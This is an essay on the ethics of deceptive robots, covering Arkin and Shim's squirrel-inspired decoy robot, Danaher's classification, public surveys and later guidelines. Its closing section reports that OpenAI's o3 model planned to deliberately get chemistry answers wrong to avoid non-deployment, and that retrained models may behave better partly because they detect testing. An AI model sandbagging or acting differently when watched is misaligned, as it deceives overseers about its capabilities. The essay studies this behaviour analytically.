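Arkin's laboratory had already written software to enforce the law of war, though it governed lethal force rather than deception. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe an "ethical governor" that checks a robot's plan to use lethal force before the robot acts. The governor blocks any attack that would break a prohibition, such as one on firing near a cultural landmark. It then checks that the robot's orders require the attack, and looks for the weapon and aim that would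 do the least collateral damage.

The prototype of the ethical governor was built in MissionLab, the software that also runs the squirrel robot. But the governor examines only lethal actions, so it would not stop a deceptive patrol from drawing fire onto a village. A rule against decoy sites near homes would fit its design, but the robot would need a reliable map.

### Three kinds of robot deception

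The philosopher John Danaher classifies robot deception by the subject of the false signal. Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, distinguishes these kinds:

| Kind | What the robot does | Example | Danaher's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| External state deception | Misleads people about the world outside itself | A medical robot exaggerates an illness to sell treatment | Judge it as if a human had done it |
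| Superficial state deception | Suggests an ability or inner state that it lacks | A robot acts as if it feels affection | Usually not really deception |
| Hidden state deception | Conceals an ability or inner state that it has | A robot looks away while a hidden camera records | The most worrying kind, and a form of betrayal |

Danaher's view of superficial state deception is his most disputed. Critics such as Sherry Turkle hold that a robot that simulates love tricks its user. Danaher answers that behaviour is the best evidence anyone has of what another human or a robot feels, so if a robot's affectionate behaviour is consistent and complete, people have no better evidence for calling it false.

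The squirrel robot mainly uses external state deception, since its stops at empty sites give a false impression of where the food is. Under Danaher's rule, the robot may do whatever a human guard may do, and few people would blame a human guard for misleading a thief.

The robot also conceals that it has seen the competitor robot and has changed its behaviour, which fits the description of hidden state deception. "Betrayal" is the wrong word here, though, because a thief has no reason to trust a guard. But if a military version mistook its own army's supply clerks for the enemy, it would mislead people who relied on it and had reason to trust it.

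Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell made a stronger case for deceptive robots in a 2017 book chapter, which Danaher discusses. They say that deception involves an ulterior motive that overrides a standing norm, such as "be truthful", and consider it acceptable when the motive serves a greater good. In an interview with Gizmodo, Isaac gave the example of a murderer looking for a victim. A robot that can lie could send the murderer the wrong way instead of only staying silent. The squirrel robot also misdirects its competitor, though it does so without speaking.

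Danaher finds their account useful but incomplete. It deals with speech, so it leaves out robots that mislead through appearance or movement. He also asks whose motive the deception serves, since a robot may be acting for its manufacturer. The squirrel robot supports both points, because it deceives by driving around and has no motive apart from its owner's.

The two sides partly agree, since Danaher accepts the greater-good test as a rule of thumb, even for hidden state deception. They differ more over how well people can protect themselves. Bridewell told Gizmodo that nobody is forced to believe a robot, because people consider the source of what they hear. Danaher reports the opposing worry that humanlike cues trigger automatic responses in people, making it harder for them to guard against deception. Bridewell's argument applies better to an enemy soldier watching a patrol, who should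 expect tricks, than to a patient with dementia.

### What people say they would accept

Cruz and colleagues, including Arkin and Wagner, asked Americans when a robot should deceive someone for that person's own good. They ran three online surveys of 100 people each in early 2023 and kept 246 of the 300 responses. The deceiver was a human in the first survey and a robot in the other two. The third survey also added videos of the robot to every scenario except swimming.

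Everyone considered four situations. An instructor falsely praises an older adult who is learning to sort pills. A swimming teacher promises to catch a child who jumps into deep water, but does not intend to. In the other two, a player lets an older adult or a child win at the board game Connect 4. The table gives the percentage of answers that accepted deception:

| Situation | Human deceiver | Robot, text only | Robot, with video |
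|---|---|---|---|
| Pill sorting, older adult | 24 | 14 | 23 |
| Swimming, child | 29 | 18 | 33 (no video) |
| Board game, older adult | 62 | 60 | 52 |
| Board game, child | 71 | 51 | 51 |

Most answers rejected deception in the dangerous situations, whoever the deceiver was. Answers were much more evenly split on deception in the games, especially when a robot was playing.

These are percentages of answers, not people. In the first survey, 86 people gave 613 answers about pill sorting. The significance tests treat these answers as independent, but one person's answers probably resemble each other, so the p-values are too small. This hardly matters for the dangerous situations, where the majorities against deception are large, but it does matter for the games.

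Cruz and colleagues conclude that people judge robots and humans similarly, but their figures fit this poorly. In the text surveys, acceptance of deception was about ten points lower for a robot than for a human in both dangerous situations, and about twenty points lower in the child's game. They also write that 37, 37 and 62 per cent of participants in the three surveys rejected deception in the games, but the answers in their table come to 33, 45 and 49 per cent. The first set may be percentages of people instead of answers.

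Most people who rejected all deception by a robot in pill sorting objected to the possible harm, which falls on the consequences side of Arkin's contrast between duty and consequences. In their written explanations, 61 per cent in the text survey and 65 per cent in the video survey mentioned the danger of a fatal mistake. In the text survey, 38 per cent said that a robot must always tell the truth, but in the video survey only 4 per cent said that robots should never lie.

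In another study, summarised in *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024), people accepted a robot's lie about the outside world if it spared someone pain. They did not accept lies about the robot's own abilities, and they usually blamed third parties such as the developers. This broadly matches Danaher's view that external state deception raises no special problem for robots.

Neither study covered a robot that deceives an opponent for its owner's benefit, so their results give little indication of how the public would judge the squirrel robot.

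### Guidelines since 2011

Arkin wrote in 2011 that researchers had "absolutely no guidelines" on robot deception, and he repeated the phrase in 2018. The claim was too strong even in 2011, because a group of academics had drawn up ethical guidelines for building robots in 2010 (World Economic Forum, 2016). Under the resulting British principles, designers should not exploit vulnerable users through deception and should make it clear that a robot is a machine.

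The engineering association IEEE discusses deception in *Ethically Aligned Design*, whose first full edition appeared in 2019. Its chapter on systems that recognise or express emotion says deception may be acceptable when it benefits the person deceived and not the system itself. The chapter adds that the designer must justify the deception and that an outside authority should certify the reasons. Its reading list includes Arkin's 2012 overview, which describes the squirrel project.

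The squirrel robot would fail the first condition because its deception disadvantages the competitor robot. But the guidance was written for machines that deal with people's feelings, and applying it to a guard robot would take it beyond its intended scope. *Is Deception in Emulated Empathy Innately Bad?* (Bakir and McStay, 2024), an IEEE Standards white paper, also discusses emotional machines.

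Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The Act exempts military systems and those built only for scientific research, so the squirrel robot would be exempt on either ground.

Arkin's remark is therefore out of date for civilian robots. It still partly applies to the kind of work he did for the Navy, because none of these documents covers when a researcher should build a robot that deceives an enemy.

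### From simulation to "small mobile robot"

In their 2012 paper, Shim and Arkin report only simulations and list experiments with real robots as future work. In an overview later that year, Arkin also says that they tested the strategy "in simulation".

Georgia Tech's December 2012 announcement, *Squirrels and Birds Inspire Researchers to Create Deceptive Robots*, gave a different impression by describing robots "able to deceive each other" and linking to a laboratory video. IEEE Spectrum then wrote that Arkin and Shim had modelled the behaviour in "a small mobile robot", and followed this with the average times from the simulation. A reader would naturally assume that a physical robot had produced those times.

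The journalists may have been right that a robot existed, since the laboratory could have filmed a demonstration between the August paper and the December release. But Shim and Arkin did not publish results from physical trials until 2014.

In the release, Arkin also gave the study a more definite military purpose, suggesting that robots guarding ammunition or supplies could use the trick to buy time "until reinforcements are able to arrive". This is a sensible use for a strategy that only delays theft, though neither the simulation nor the physical trials included reinforcements. Machine Design repeated the passage almost word for word, and Shim lists Wired UK, Popular Science and Engadget among the other outlets that covered the work.

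### Deceiving people for their own good

Shim and Arkin were already planning in 2012 to extend their work beyond guarding supplies. In that year's paper, they suggested that deceptive robots might calm victims or patients, or help students learn, and they proposed experiments with human subjects. In 2013 they published a classification of robot deception and its benefits for human-robot interaction. In their 2014 report, they asked whether deception can benefit the person deceived, and compared such deception to a doctor's use of a placebo.

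Papers on search and rescue and on deceptive feedback followed in 2015 and 2016. By 2018, Arkin counted deception that benefits the person deceived (the "mark") as a fourth kind his laboratory had demonstrated. The squirrel robot's misdirection was one of the others.

This change fit poorly with Bond and Robinson's definition, because a comforting lie may benefit the listener but not the communicator. In 2014, Shim and Arkin dealt with this by applying the definition to animals and treating kind lies as a feature of human deception.

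The new work on care robots had kinder aims but also raised a harder ethical problem. The squirrel robot misleads an opponent, who has no claim to its honesty. Misleading someone who depends on the robot for care is much closer to what Danaher calls betrayal.

### How later writers use the work

Later writers often cite this second line of research instead of the squirrel robot. Danaher cites Shim and Arkin's 2016 paper among works that find some robot deception tolerable or even necessary. Cruz and colleagues cite the 2013 classification on when deception may be appropriate and the 2016 paper for the pill-sorting task, but they do not cite the 2012 study. *Online Learning of Deceptive Policies under Intermittent Observation* (2025), a robotics paper, cites the 2013 classification and Arkin's 2018 essay.

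*Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) borrows a distinction between "showing the false" and "hiding the true" from the military theorists Bell and Whaley. The squirrel robot does both when it stops at empty sites and stays away from its real caches.

Other researchers have tested robot deception on people, which the squirrel project did not do. In *Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception for Robotic and Interactive Game Applications* (2019), a simulated robot deceived people over several encounters, more successfully than one that chose among deceptive strategies at random. Most participants said they enjoyed the experience.

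AI safety researchers have mostly been interested in systems that learn to deceive during training, which are the subject of, for instance, a well-known 2024 survey by Park, Goldstein and colleagues. Shim and Arkin wrote the squirrel robot's deception by hand, so it falls outside that subject and would be poor evidence that AI systems tend to become deceptive.

### Programmed and emergent deception

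Robots had already developed deception that no one had programmed. In 2007 Dario Floreano and colleagues evolved the controllers of small robots that searched for food and could signal with lights. They copied the more successful controllers into the next generation with random changes. Groups of genetically similar robots evolved signals that helped one another find food. Unrelated robots that competed individually evolved misleading signals, and their groups did worse overall.

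Shim and Arkin designed the deception themselves, including when it begins, whereas Floreano's team chose the lights, the food and the rules of selection but not the false signals.

In September 2025, OpenAI and the safety-testing company Apollo Research described a more recent case, involving a language model. During a test, OpenAI's o3 model came across a document saying it would not be deployed if it scored too well in chemistry. In its written reasoning, the model planned to get some answers wrong on purpose. The testers had built the situation to see whether this would happen, but nobody had programmed the model to hide its ability.

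The difference matters most when removing the deception. Anyone with the squirrel robot's program can find the trigger for the deceptive patrol and delete it. OpenAI and Apollo had to retrain their models, which made covert behaviour much rarer in tests but did not eliminate it. They also could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the models detecting that they were being tested.
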